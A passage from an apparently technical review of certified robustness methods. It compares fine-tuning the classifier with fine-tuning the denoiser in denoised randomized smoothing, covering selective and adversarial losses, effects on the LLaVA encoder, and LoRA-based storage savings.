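| 0 | 69.0 → 72.5 | 67.8 → 74.0 |
| 0.5 | 42.4 → 44.0 | 54.6 → 60.6 |
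| 1.0 | 26.6 → 27.5 | 40.4 → 48.0 |
| 1.5 | 19.0 → 19.9 | 28.0 → 33.6 |
| 2.0 | 14.6 → 14.1 | 15.6 → 17.0 |

The base classifiers and the rules for choosing σ differ, and the ImageNet denoiser had little training, so the table doesn't show which approach is better.

In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out that some denoised images no longer show the original object, so fine-tuning the classifier to give them the original label teaches it something false. Their selective loss averages cross-entropy over only the denoised copies that the classifier already labels correctly. If the classifier gets every copy wrong, they keep the one with the highest score for the true class, because otherwise training would stall at the start.

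The classifier's answer is an imperfect test of whether an image still shows the object, because the classifier can also misclassify a recognisable but difficult image. Jang and colleagues repeat the selection at every training step, so excluded images can return to the loss as the classifier improves.

One added loss is adversarial and applies only to images whose denoised copies are all classified correctly. Training searches near each copy for the small alteration that moves the classifier's probabilities furthest from their average over the copies, then adjusts the classifier to resist it. With four copies, the loss applies in about 66% of steps to an image that the classifier gets right 90% of the time, but in only 13% of steps to one it gets right 60% of the time. The loss therefore mainly serves to enlarge the certified radius of images that the classifier already gets right by a wide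 margin.

On ImageNet at radius 2.0, this raised certified accuracy to 39.4%, compared with 29.5% for Carlini and colleagues' pipeline. This gain is far larger than any Jeong and Shin obtained by fine-tuning the denoiser, but their pipelines started from much lower certified accuracy at that radius and used no adversarial loss. The same kind of loss could in principle train a denoiser through a frozen classifier, but none of these papers tried it.

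Hedayatnia and colleagues also chose to adapt the classifier, in their case to the drift between denoised and original images.

Changing the classifier gives up some of the appeal of denoised smoothing, because customers of a vision service can't fine-tune a model they can only query. Jeong and Shin argue that tuning the denoiser suits such models better, but their losses also need gradients through the classifier. Customers would have to get these gradients from a surrogate model, whereas Jeong and Shin's experiments certify the same classifier that supplied the gradients.

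Jeong and Shin point out that the best results require a separately fine-tuned classifier for each noise level σ, so a cascade with three levels would need three classifiers in memory but only one diffusion denoiser.

Changing a shared encoder can also harm the systems built on it. Xia and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 100 science questions with unattacked images. It answered 54% correctly with its original encoder, but 49% and 38% with two encoders that other researchers had retrained to resist attacks. Accuracy stayed at 54% when the denoiser was placed in front of the original encoder. The retrained encoders were trained on adversarial images instead of denoised ones, so fine-tuning on denoised images could reduce accuracy less.

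Jang and colleagues reduce the storage needed by updating only about 1% of the classifier's parameters on ImageNet. They use LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices, BA. If W is 768 × 768, it holds 589,824 numbers, while B and A of rank 4 hold 6,144 together. A company can store one such addition for each noise level and remove it to recover the original classifier. The company still has to validate the altered classifier, and it needs access to the weights for training.
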